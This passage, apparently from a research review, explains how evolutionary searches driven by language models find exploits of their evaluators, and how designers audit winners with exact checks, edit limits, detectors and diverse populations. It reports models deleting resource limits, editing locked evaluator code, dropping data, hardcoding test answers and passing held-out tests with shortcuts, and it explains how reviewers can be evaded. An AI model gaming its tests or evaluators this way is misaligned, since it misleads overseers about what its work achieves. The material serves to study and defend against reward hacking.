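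The comparison also covers only about the first fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used, because the researchers had just 8,000 samples per task and those samples used no more tokens than that. At that point, doubling the number of samples added less than 4% on any task, while evolution was still improving. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their margins as lower bounds. A longer search would probably favour evolution more, but it would also have more chances to find a rare exploit.

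### Exact checks of the output

Neither geometry task in Oved and colleagues' study had any winning exploits, and both evaluators check the program's output directly. For circle packing, the evaluator only has to confirm that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, which means comparing 325 pairs for 26 circles. The check doesn't depend on how the program found the circles.

The task alone does not explain the absence of exploits. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) evolved programs for packing 26 circles into a square of side 1, with the sum of the radii as the score. Some of their programs scored more than 10 billion. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the score cannot exceed √(26/π), or about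 2.88. A single line of code checking scores against this limit could have rejected those programs, but it would not have caught an exploit with a false score of 2.7.

Exploits were also more likely in Ishibashi and colleagues' search because it used a more capable model, which worked as a coding agent that could read files, run programs and correct its own errors before submitting a candidate. An agent with that much access may be able to inspect or change the evaluator, whereas the model in Oved and colleagues' runs only supplied code.

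Exact checks are harder when a condition applies to infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" verifiers, which checked a condition such as "this function is never negative" at only a limited number of points. Suppose the evaluator tests a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at each of those points but falls to −1 halfway between them.

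A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. The evaluator needs a limit on how steep the function can be. If its slope stays between -2 and 2, the function can fall by at most 0.1 between a test point and the midpoint to the next one. A value of at least 0.1 at every test point then guarantees that the function is never negative.

The mathematician Gergely Bérczi met a similar problem when using AlphaEvolve on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), the task was to reconstruct a graph from a set of "cards", each showing the graph with one point removed. The evaluator made cards from the program's answer and checked whether they matched the originals. For speed, early versions compared cards by a hash, a short code computed from a graph's structure.

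Different graphs can have the same hash. For example, common versions of the method Bérczi used cannot distinguish a hexagon from two separate triangles, because every point in both has exactly two neighbours. A search could therefore end up matching hashes instead of graphs. Once this became a realistic risk, Bérczi switched to exact comparisons, at least for the smaller graphs.

The numbering of the points on the cards could also reveal the answer. If each point kept the same number on every card, a program could line the cards up by matching the numbers. The evaluator therefore renumbered each card at random, repeated the test five times and used the worst score. Under these conditions, the final programs reconstructed all 1,420 graphs in one test set and all 896 in another. The exact checks establish that those answers were right, but they do not prove that the programs work on every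 graph, and Bérczi presents the general claims as conjectures.

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction within a finite version of space. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions that worked for infinitely many primes. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the set's size. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

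In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for the 2025 version of AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. As proof systems improve, they can extend exact checking to harder problems, but they verify only the statement someone has written down. They also take too long to apply to thousands of candidates, so in this case the search used a score that was faster to compute, the average size of the sets for a range of primes.

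### Limits on what the model may edit

A designer can let the language model change one part of a program and lock the rest. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked sections.

In one full rewrite of a PRISM program, the model deleted the variable that set the memory limit. The new program caught and ignored the resulting error, so it ran without a limit. In a Cloudcast rewrite, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes, but the new program left out some of the data and cut costs by 90%. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

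Software has to enforce the limits. Poudel and colleagues put markers around the code that the model was allowed to change and assumed that OpenEvolve would reject edits elsewhere, but the version they used did not. Its standard prompt never mentioned the markers, and the code that applied the edits did not check them.

This affected their longest run. At cycle 1,073, the best program scored 90.7, close to the project's best policy at 91.2, while discarding 83% of the cache. At cycle 1,264, a program from a different line of descent scored 95.6 using the same exploit as before: an edit had changed the locked code that selected the entries, so the program kept all of them. The search did not keep the program from cycle 1,073, and the researchers reported that program's result instead of the final one.

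Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers. They also suggest mentioning the markers in the prompt and checking that outputs contain every entry. The output check matters more here because counting the entries would have stopped all of the exploits. Enforcing the markers would have stopped only the exploit from the long run, since the earlier ones arose in code that the model was allowed to change.

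Limiting what the model can edit need not make the results worse. In the cache project, narrowing the editable code to the scoring formula helped the search reach 90.1, compared with 73.4 in an earlier run of the same length. The narrower version also listed useful measurements that the model had not used before, so the limits may not explain all of the improvement. In other tasks, the best solution may require changes to code that the designer has locked.

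*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a more permissive method. The model may change any part of a program that trains a small language model, but when the evaluator runs the program, it restores the important settings, including the training data, the test data and the formula that measures prediction error. A search of about 900 programs cut the time needed to reach the required accuracy from the previous record of 175.2 seconds to 172.7. This shows that a search can find useful improvements under these restrictions, but it doesn't measure how many exploits they stop. The designer also has to know in advance which settings to restore.

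### Review before the search

AlphaEvolve's critique agent reviews each setup before the search begins, using a list of exploit patterns that the developers had already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent identified common problems effectively, but that exploits still often emerged during the searches. They describe the evidence for their tools as limited and did not compare searches with and without the critique.

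A short trial search can reveal exploits that nobody has listed. Bérczi ran about ten separate searches for each problem, lasting from a few hours to two days, and used the results to close loopholes and improve the tests. The participants in the AlphaEvolve study worked similarly, starting with short searches and moving to longer ones as they refined the setup.

A setup can still pass its trial and fail in the main search. An exploit as rare as the one in transaction scheduling has a 2.5% chance of appearing in a trial of 200 programs and a 46% chance in a search of 5,000, about the number Bérczi's longer runs produced.

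Changing the score to help the search can also introduce new loopholes. One participant wanted a small number of planes that together cut every edge of a geometric figure. The search made little progress because the score gave no credit for partial solutions, so the participant and an AlphaEvolve developer discussed rewarding constructions that cut most of the edges. The participant pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The developer suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that complete solutions would still score best.

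Bérczi handled partial credit in much the same way. A reconstructed graph earned some points for having the right number of lines, but matching the cards counted for far more, so a program could not raise its score by getting the simpler measures right at the expense of the reconstruction.

### Keeping flagged programs from becoming parents

An evaluator can also remove exploits as they appear. Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues, uses a second language model to check each candidate's code for exploits of the evaluator after scoring. A program that this detector flags cannot become a parent, so it cannot pass the exploit to offspring, though the same exploit may appear again.

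The researchers tested Vesper on circle packing with two models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. They gave every search the same number of tokens and ran each version twice. In some versions, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives the best valid score for each version. For searches without the detector, the researchers excluded scores above 3, which are impossible.

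| Model | Database | Best with detector | Best without detector | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that detection helped the stronger model. Detection kept impossible scores from being reported as the best result, but the table shows no improvement in the best valid score. The detector also used tokens that could have gone into the search, and with GPT-5.2-Codex, searches with the detector produced about a quarter fewer programs.

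These searches may have been a poor test of excluding exploits, since valid programs reached excellent scores even when exploits were allowed to reproduce. Exclusion should help more when an exploit displaces valid programs, as happened in the long cache run. Two runs on one task are too few to estimate the benefit. The detector can also make mistakes, and because selection relies on it, any exploit it misses can spread as before.

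The experiment also suggests that stronger models produce more exploits. The detector flagged none of the cheaper model's programs, and without the detector its best scores were all possible. The cheaper model wrote fewer programs, about 100 per search, but this probably does not explain the difference. At 7.8%, the lower of the stronger model's exploit rates, the chance of finding no exploits among 100 independent programs would be less than 0.1%. However, the experiment compared only two models on one task, and Oved and colleagues found winning exploits with GPT-5 mini, which is not a leading model.

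Excluding every faulty program can discard good ideas. ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, uses only correct programs as parents, but Cheng and colleagues report a search in which a program that timed out after 600 seconds became the best of the run after the model repaired it to finish in 2.6 seconds. A program that crashes or runs too slowly can stay in the archive with a low score and do little harm. An exploit has a high score, so the evaluator has to lower that score or bar the program from breeding.

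## Checking the winners on a limited budget

An audit checks a high-scoring candidate using a method that was not used to select it. For example, the designer of the office robot might select controllers by the weight of dirt they collect, then have an inspector spend half an hour examining the room the winner cleaned. The inspection results were not used to choose parents, so the search could not optimize controllers to pass it.

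Once inspection results affect which controllers breed, the inspection is part of the fitness function. It may still be excellent, but the designer now needs a different check to test the winners.

### How a check loses its independence

Suppose the inspector misses 5% of exploits because they hide dirt where the inspector never looks. If inspections happen only after the search, a winning exploit has a 5% chance of passing. But if every controller must pass an inspection before it can breed, only the exploits the inspector misses leave offspring. The offspring inherit the hiding place, so after some generations the inspector may miss nearly every exploit in the population, even though the inspections are as careful as before. The organisms that stopped replicating when Ofria tested them spread in this way.

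A designer can cause a milder version of the problem by rerunning the search after each failed inspection. Suppose 90% of searches end in an exploit, and the inspector passes every legitimate winner but misses 5% of exploits at random. A designer who runs one search, and gives up if the winner fails, has a 4.5% chance of adopting an exploit. Repeating the search until a winner passes raises that chance to 31%, because more exploits are inspected and each is still missed 5% of the time.

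Moving a good check into the search can still make sense. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a method for evolving AI agents that use software tools, does this by turning the differences between a weak model's result and a stronger model's into test cases. It uses these to revise the evaluator that guides the search, while a separate verifier still judges the outcome. In the stage that revised the evaluators and reran the searches for three tasks, the revisions used under 1% of the tokens.

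*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a check can reveal if it was not used in selection. The study had language models write test inputs for programming problems, then mutated the inputs and kept up to three per problem that exposed the largest number of faulty programs. One accepted program supplied the "correct" output for each input. This evaluator was unreliable when an input broke the rules of the problem, because a faulty program's output could then differ from the accepted program's without revealing a real fault.

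On 114 problems, mutation and selection appeared to raise the share of faulty programs detected by 11.6 percentage points for one model and 12.6 for the other. The faulty programs used to measure these gains had played no part in selection, but the same accepted program supplied the answers in both cases, so the held-out score had the same weakness. Liang and colleagues then kept the selected inputs fixed and ran each one through the other accepted programs. After they discarded every input on which any of these programs failed or disagreed, the gains fell to 2.1 and 2.2 points.

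They did not replace the discarded inputs. If they had substituted the next-best input each time, the choice of tests would have depended partly on the other accepted programs, and those programs' agreement would no longer have been an independent check.

### A held-out test used once per run

It is less clear whether a test counts as an audit if the search uses it only once, at the end. AIRA2, an evolutionary system from Meta that builds machine-learning models, works this way. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave the system 80% of the labelled data for training. They used one hidden tenth to compute fitness scores during the search and another to choose which candidate to submit.

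The last tenth never influenced breeding, so the population could not adapt to it. But the winner was chosen by its score on the last tenth, so that score is probably a little too high, as the best of many scores tends to be. The score is useful for choosing a candidate but not for reporting how good that candidate is, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues used separate test data for the report. If a designer reads the result, changes the setup and runs the search again, the last tenth also begins to guide a second, slower search, in which the designer's changes act as the mutations.

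In experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, choosing the winner on the unused tenth gave only marginally different results from choosing it on the data that guided the search. Results improved much more when every candidate received the same hidden evaluation, instead of agents reporting their own scores on data splits they chose. This change raised the system's average rank among human competitors by 13 percentile points after 24 hours and 18 after 72. They conclude that evaluation noise caused most of the "overfitting" in earlier work, though they expect that real overfitting could appear with more computation. The new procedure changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

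### The statistics of repeated use

Reusing a held-out test can cause more error when earlier answers influence later queries. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the largest error for k queries on n held-out cases as roughly √(log k / n) when the queries are fixed in advance. When each query can depend on earlier answers, the error can approach √(k / n).

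Suppose a designer writes 1,000 programs that answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The designer finishes all of them before testing them on the same 10,000 questions. Luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average, or 51.6%.

Now suppose the designer uses those scores to build one more program. It reverses the answers of every guesser that scored below 50%, keeps the answers of the others, and takes a majority vote. On the same 10,000 questions, its expected accuracy is about

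Φ(√(2k/(πn))) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. After the reversals, each guesser is right on about 50.4% of the held-out questions, and the vote combines 1,000 of these tiny advantages. On new questions the program is still guessing. With 4,000 guessers, the best single score would rise only to 51.8%, while the vote would reach 69%.

Only the last query depended on earlier answers, so a single round of adaptation is enough to cause a large error. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example with a linear model. Crossover could have the same effect in an evolutionary search, because it combines parts of parents that did well on the same cases.

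The error can also mislead someone who is trying to be careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. The analyst kept only attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The agreement between the sets would have looked like confirmation, but the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the attributes.

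As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If a candidate's average scores on the training and held-out data are close, the program returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting.

### A reviewer who only rejects

Rejecting a candidate is a form of selection if it stops the candidate from breeding, as it does in Ishibashi and colleagues' system, even when the reviewer gives the search no score to optimize. A rejection reveals less than a numerical score would, and the 2015 paper shows how to calculate the difference.

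Suppose the reviewer judges candidates on a fixed set of held-out cases, and those cases have a one-in-a-million chance of being badly misleading about any candidate written in advance. If the reviewer rejects at most two of the first 100 candidates, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible histories of passes and rejections. Any of these could have led the search to the next candidate, so the chance that the cases badly mislead the reviewer about that candidate is at most 5,051 in a million, or about 0.5%. If the reviewer can reject any number of candidates, there are 2^100 possible histories and the calculation gives no useful guarantee. A reviewer who rejects almost everything also reveals little, because passes are then rare.

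This guarantee covers bad luck in the choice of cases, but not a blind spot that would remain however many cases the reviewer used. If an inspector never looks under the rug, candidates that hide things there can still take over the population, even if the inspector gives only one-word answers.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a similar limit on feedback. AI research agents revised machine-learning models step by step and learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best on held-out data. With 5,000 held-out cases, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A designer may therefore lose little by hiding the scores,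 at least in a search that keeps one best solution. A search that ranks a whole population needs more information.

Agents that saw full scores hardly overfitted either, so the worst case seems uncommon in ordinary use. Feldman and colleagues found that the worst case is harder to reach when each question has many possible answers. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 categories, gained only about 3% from 5,000 queries on 50,000 images.

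Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the held-out examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on untouched data. The researchers then described each model's strategy in at most 128 tokens and had a fresh agent rebuild the model from the description and the training data. The rebuilt models fell short of the originals at all 38 of those checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding is therefore a good audit for memorised answers, but it would not catch an exploit that is easy to describe, such as tipping over the plant pot.

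### Why the top of the ranking is the hardest place to check

Exploits collect at the top of the ranking because they score highly. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. Suppose that 69 exploits rank above a legitimate candidate, and that the designer will adopt the highest-ranked candidate that passes a review.

If the reviewer misses each exploit independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of the 69 passes is

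1 − 0.95^69 ≈ 97%.

The designer therefore almost always adopts an exploit, even though the reviewer catches 95% of them. Lower in the ranking, where perhaps 1% of candidates are exploits, only about one in 2,000 of the candidates that pass the same review would be an exploit.

If all 69 use one trick, the reviewer may catch them all or miss them all. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of missing the trick, the designer adopts an exploit 5% of the time, which is much better than 97%. But when the reviewer misses it, 69 candidates in a row pass, which looks like strong evidence that they are sound, even though reviewing 69 copies of a trick provides hardly more information than reviewing one.

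The 5% figure may also be too optimistic for the top-scoring candidates. Exploits rank among them because they score well on the evaluator, and a review that relies on similar evidence will tend to miss the same exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems with visible tests and held back up to 30% of the tests. On 145 of the problems, Claude Code wrote six programs that passed the visible tests with shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. Three of the six also passed the held-out tests, because both sets came from the same collection and left the same cases uncovered.

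### How to spend ten inspections

Suppose the designer can inspect only ten of the 100 highest-scoring controllers. Unknown to the designer, the top 80 tip over the plant pot, the next 15 empty the waste bin and vacuum up the contents, and the last five clean the carpet properly.

Inspecting the top ten controllers would use the whole budget on the plant-pot exploit. The designer would learn about that one exploit but have no usable robot. Ten controllers chosen at random would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five that don't exploit the fitness function.

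Inspecting one controller from each distinct strategy would take three inspections and find both exploits and the controllers that really clean. This depends on grouping the controllers by what they do. Grouping them by code or settings might split the plant-pot controllers into dozens of groups, just as the 69 programs with the same exploit all differed from one another. Grouping them by recorded routes would separate the strategies better, but could still put a robot that really cleans with one that hides dirt along the same route.

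The designer could also look for disagreement between quick measures, such as the weight of dirt in the container and a photograph of the carpet. A robot that spills soil on the carpet would score well on weight and badly on the photograph. Inspecting such cases finds exploits efficiently, but it will miss any exploit that satisfies both measures. For example, a robot could fill its container by taking soil neatly from the pot and make the carpet look clean by pushing the dirt under the rug. The designer therefore also has to inspect some controllers that both measures rate highly.

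Gabor and colleagues used automated checks in this way to choose what to review by hand. They ran held-out tests, checked for edited test files and used several language models as judges, then reviewed 27 flagged problems. The best judges made no errors on problems with clear specifications. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour, and people only spot-checked the unflagged solutions. An exploit that every automated check missed would probably have counted as a legitimate solution.

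If luck is the main source of error, the designer should inspect the top scorers, since re-testing exposes lucky scores. If exploits are likely, it is better to inspect a sample of controllers from each strategy first, drop the strategies that fail, and then inspect the best controllers from those that remain. The designer should keep one inspection for the final choice, in a room not used before, because the earlier inspections have already influenced selection. In surrogate-assisted searches, inspections also provide data for refitting the model, and the candidates that improve the model most may not be the ones most likely to win.

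Inspecting a few randomly chosen controllers helps to estimate how many exploits the other methods miss, but small samples give weak assurance. If 20 random controllers all pass an inspection that never misses an exploit, up to 14% of the population could still be exploits, at 95% confidence.

Some audits take little enough effort to cover every candidate. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a search in which language-model agents write and test programs. In some runs, the feedback after a failed evaluation included program output and error traces, which might have helped an agent gain access to the evaluator. An audit of those runs found no access to the evaluator or to the hidden problems. Reading logs can expose tampering that leaves a trace, but it would not expose a robot that raises its score by vacuuming up potting soil, because the robot's log would look normal.

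### What an exact check or a formal proof leaves open

An exact checker stays reliable however often a search uses it, whereas a held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the checker compares every pair of circles for overlap, there is no sample of cases for the search to overfit. The designer can therefore use it on every candidate in every generation without a separate audit of the no-overlap condition. The same is true of a formal proof, provided the proof-checking software is sound.

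The designer may still have checked the wrong condition. In Gabor and colleagues' benchmark, nine of the 154 problems had tests that accepted only one of several valid answers or included cases that broke the problem's rules. Some correct programs could not pass these tests, even though the comparison with the stored answer was exact. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145.

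A proof can mislead the designer in a similar way. Suppose a computer verifies that every schedule in a set finishes on time, but a mistake in the definition leaves the set empty. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover any schedule the designer might use. Likewise, a proof that a controller never drives a robot into a wall applies only to the robot and room described in the mathematics. The real robot may still hit a wall if its wheels slip and the mathematics assumes they don't.

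The audit therefore has to cover the statement. The designer can test it on a known good solution, a known bad one and an empty one. It also helps to prove that at least one object meets the assumptions, and to have a second person use the plain-language description to write the condition independently. This work is worthwhile because the designer does it once per statement, not once per candidate. The designer has to repeat it if the search can alter the statement as well as the solution.

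### People as the expensive measurement

For many tasks, the best available measurement is a person's judgement. Lehman suggests using interactive evolution, in which people choose the parents, to reduce both side effects and reward hacking, since a person can object to a problem, such as a broken vase, that nobody thought to penalize in the fitness function.

At ten seconds per candidate, a person would need 278 hours for the office search's 100,000 evaluations. An hour is enough for only 360 candidates, or 30 generations of 12. User fatigue from such monotonous work probably does the most harm late in a search, when the candidates are similar and choosing between them takes more care.

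Dividing the judging among many people helps, although they may want different things. A surrogate model that learns one person's preferences also helps, but it needs some of that person's judgements for training. Someone willing to make 360 judgements might use 300 to train the model and save 60 for checking the winners. If they later train the model on those 60 too, they will need new judgements to check its winners.

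Lehman also discusses richer guidance than choosing parents, such as demonstrating the task, giving advice, or stepping in while a robot is acting. A person who stops the robot just before it hits a vase identifies the mistake much more precisely than one who gives the whole trial a low rating. Researchers in reinforcement learning have trained models on such interventions to block unsafe actions later, and Lehman suggests doing the same for evolved robots.

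People who choose the parents are part of the evaluator. If they judged each room at a glance, asking them to approve the winner the same way would add almost nothing. An auditor needs information the choosers did not have, such as a second camera angle, expert knowledge or permission to look under the rug.

The auditor should also not know what answer to expect. Liang and colleagues had two doctoral students judge 300 test inputs on which the accepted programs had disagreed. The students saw the problem and the input, but not which method had produced the input, how the programs had behaved or what the other student had decided. Both judged an estimated 94.4% of such inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. Disagreement between programs was therefore strong evidence that an input was invalid, but discarding every disputed input also removed some valid ones.

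A designer can plant known exploits among the candidates to estimate how many a human reviewer misses. A reviewer who finds 19 out of 20 has an estimated miss rate of 5% for exploits of that kind. The miss rate for new exploits may be much higher, because the designer can plant only exploits that somebody has already recognised.

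## Diverse populations as a protection against exploits

If the whole population consists of exploits, an inspector who rejects them all leaves the designer with nothing to use. Some evolutionary methods maintain many kinds of behaviour instead of converging on whatever scores highest, so their populations might still contain a legitimate solution that scores lower than the exploit.

### Three ways to reward variety

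Each of these methods needs a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers recording what a candidate did in its trial. For the office robot, it could be the share of time spent in each quarter of the room.

Novelty search uses the description and ignores fitness altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a fitness function can steer a search away from its own objective. In a maze, for instance, rewarding closeness to the exit fills the population with robots stuck in a dead end beside it. Novelty search compares each candidate's description with those of the rest of the population and of an archive of earlier candidates. The score used for selection is

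novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k,

where d₁ to d_k are the distances to the k most similar descriptions. A robot that spends its trial in a corner no other robot has visited gets a high score, even if it cleans nothing. An exploit gains no advantage from its fitness, but neither does a good cleaner.

*Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* adds a limited form of fitness back to novelty search. Lehman and Stanley evolved virtual creatures, which tend to converge on a single body because selection rewards the one that is easiest to exploit. They scored each creature on its novelty and on how its fitness compared with that of its nearest neighbours in behaviour. Selection favoured creatures that no other creature beat on both scores. A tower that falls over therefore competes mainly with other falling towers, so a clumsy walker has time to improve.

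MAP-Elites, the grid-based method, replaces the neighbours with fixed cells. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the procedure:

1. The designer chooses a fitness function and a few dimensions of behaviour, and divides each dimension into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell.
2. The computer tests some random candidates and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour, keeping only the fittest in each cell.
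3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
4. It tests the copy, recording both fitness and behaviour.
5. The copy enters its own cell if that cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. The computer then returns to step 3.

In step 3, the computer picks a cell without regard to fitness, so an exploit that holds one of 1,000 occupied cells supplies about one parent in 1,000. Under tournament selection, the same exploit could take over a population of 200 in about ten generations. An exploit can still spread if its offspring behave differently enough to land in other cells and score higher than the occupants. Mouret and Clune note that the population is diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space", which the designer chose.

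### The argument for protection

The argument that diversity protects against exploits has four premises:

1. Legitimate solutions behave differently from exploits.
2. The behaviour description records the difference.
3. A legitimate solution, once found, survives among candidates that behave as it does.
4. Someone can pick it out at an affordable cost.

If all four hold, a designer can get a usable candidate from a search with a flawed fitness function without knowing about the flaw beforehand.

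Exploits usually behave differently from legitimate solutions. A tower that falls over moves nothing like a creature that walks, and a robot that tips over a plant pot has to drive to the pot. But a program that plans data transfers can choose the same routes as a legitimate program and also report a false price, so no description of the routes would distinguish the two.

An exploit is also hard to separate from legitimate work when a candidate can do both. Suppose a robot cleans the carpet for nine minutes and vacuums up potting soil in the tenth. It behaves almost exactly like a robot that only cleans, so in most grids the two would share a cell. The robot that vacuums up potting soil would occupy the cell because it collects more dirt.

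### Four algorithms and two ways to tamper

An experiment published in 2023 tested whether diverse populations keep legitimate solutions when candidates can tamper with their reward. It used two tasks from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time for 100 steps. The search used the visible reward as fitness. A hidden safety score counted only reward the agent earned in the intended way.

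In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area. It earns a point for every step the diamond is there and loses a point per step for each rock there. Stepping on one special square reverses the sign of the reward for diamonds, and stepping on another reverses it for rocks. An agent that reverses the sign for rocks can push them in as well and earn more than 200 points, while the best legitimate solution earns 93.

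In Tomato Watering, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns points for plants that appear watered. Standing on one particular square makes all the plants appear watered, so an agent can stay there and earn the maximum of about 54 points. A person doing the task properly scores about 16.

The four algorithms were NEAT, novelty search, novelty search with local competition, and MAP-Elites. All of them evolved neural networks with the same mutation and crossover. NEAT alone selects purely on reward, and it preserves variety only in the networks' genes. Each version ran ten times on each task, with a million evaluations per run.

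The experimenters gave the three diversity methods two kinds of description of the agent's behavior. The task-specific description was the final positions of the diamond and rocks in the first task, and the number of plants watered and squares visited in the second. The generic description was the full list of the agent's 100 moves, except in MAP-Elites, which used the number of moves in each of the four directions because a grid with 100 dimensions would have far too many cells.

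The table summarises the legitimate solutions that each version produced.

| Method | Description | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | None | None kept | None; best safety score about 5 |
| Novelty search | Task-specific | Best solution found in every run | Better than NEAT, but well short of a person |
| Novelty search | Generic | None kept | None |
| Local competition and MAP-Elites | Task-specific | Best solution kept in every run | Some in every run, the best close to a person's score |
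| Local competition and MAP-Elites | Generic | Best solution kept in many runs | None |

NEAT's early populations in Rocks and Diamonds included some fairly safe networks, but selection replaced them with networks that tampered. NEAT protects genetic variety, but many different networks can behave the same way, and NEAT's best networks all ended up tampering.

Tampering also spread through the successful populations. With task-specific descriptions, average reward and the share of candidates that tampered kept rising in both quality-diversity methods, while the legitimate solutions survived as a minority.

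The generic description failed in Tomato Watering because many routes lead to the tampering square. Two agents that take different routes and then stand on that square have different lists of moves, so the search counted them as different behaviours. In all ten runs of local competition, every network in the final population tampered.

In Rocks and Diamonds, by contrast, the generic description left a larger share of the population near the best legitimate solution than the task-specific one did. A MAP-Elites grid based on final positions has a cell for every arrangement of the diamond and rocks, but the designer wants only a few of those arrangements. Many combinations of moves lead to the right arrangement, so a grid based on moves can hold many legitimate solutions.

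The experimenters attribute the difference between the tasks to how hard tampering is. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering takes more skill than pushing the diamond, so the search can find the legitimate solution first. In Tomato Watering, every algorithm except novelty search found the maximum reward within its first 100 evaluations. Watering requires a network that reacts to small changes in the plants, and early, imperfect versions of that network earn much less than one that stands still on the right square.

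Both worlds are very small, and the comparison was not entirely equal. NEAT had a population of 200, while the task-specific MAP-Elites grid had 10,000 cells in Rocks and Diamonds and 3,600 in Tomato Watering. Some of the advantage of MAP-Elites may come from its capacity to keep more solutions.

### The description is another proxy

The main objection to relying on diversity is that it replaces one specification problem with another. A designer whose fitness function failed to distinguish watering from tampering now has to write a description that distinguishes them.

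The task-specific description in Tomato Watering is open to this objection. It counted the plants that the agent had actually watered, which is very close to the true objective. A designer who can count them reliably even when the agent tampers could reward the count directly.

The result in Rocks and Diamonds is better evidence for diversity. The final positions of the objects do not show whether the agent stepped on a special square, and the description does not favour any arrangement over another. The designer only had to realise that the positions of the objects mattered.

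A behaviour description can be easier to write than a fitness function because it only has to separate behaviours, not rank them. A description that records where every object in the office ends up would separate robots that tip over the plant pot or break the vase from robots that do neither, even if the person who wrote it never thought of potting soil. But it would put a robot that hides dirt under the rug in the same cell as one that removes it.

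A poor description gives no protection. If the grid sorts office robots into ten ranges of average speed, the search may well return ten robots that differ in speed but all tip over the plant pot.

The designer also can't record every dimension, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten ranges per dimension, three dimensions make 1,000 cells, but ten dimensions make ten billion. A search of a million evaluations would leave nearly all of those cells empty, and few candidates would compete for the same cell.

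*AutoQD* (2025) presents a method for discovering diverse behaviours automatically, which would save the designer from writing a description of behaviour. It is still an open question whether automatic descriptions would preserve legitimate solutions when tampering is easy. A method based on large differences in behaviour might well separate robots by speed rather than by where the dirt came from.

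The QD score, the usual measure of success for quality-diversity methods, would not reveal the problem. *AutoQD* defines it as the total fitness of all candidates in the archive. This total rises when an exploit replaces a legitimate solution that scores lower, or when an exploit with positive fitness fills an empty cell.

### Surviving in a cell

Even with a good description, a legitimate solution keeps its cell only if no other solution in that cell scores higher. Rocks and Diamonds was favourable in this respect, because an agent that finishes with the diamond in the goal area and the rocks outside gains nothing from reversing the sign for rocks, unless it had rocks in the area earlier. Tampering raises the score mostly in other cells, where the rocks end up in the goal area.

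Diversity does not protect against a flaw that candidates in any cell can exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a MAP-Elites search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The search produced prompts so strange that the scoring model classified safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that did not work. Sorting the prompts by type could not help, because a prompt of any type could be strange.

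Novelty search offers even less protection, because it does not compare fitness within a niche. In Rocks and Diamonds, some of its runs found the best legitimate solution and then lost it. That solution may have stopped counting as novel once the population contained enough similar behaviour.

### Finding the legitimate solutions in the archive

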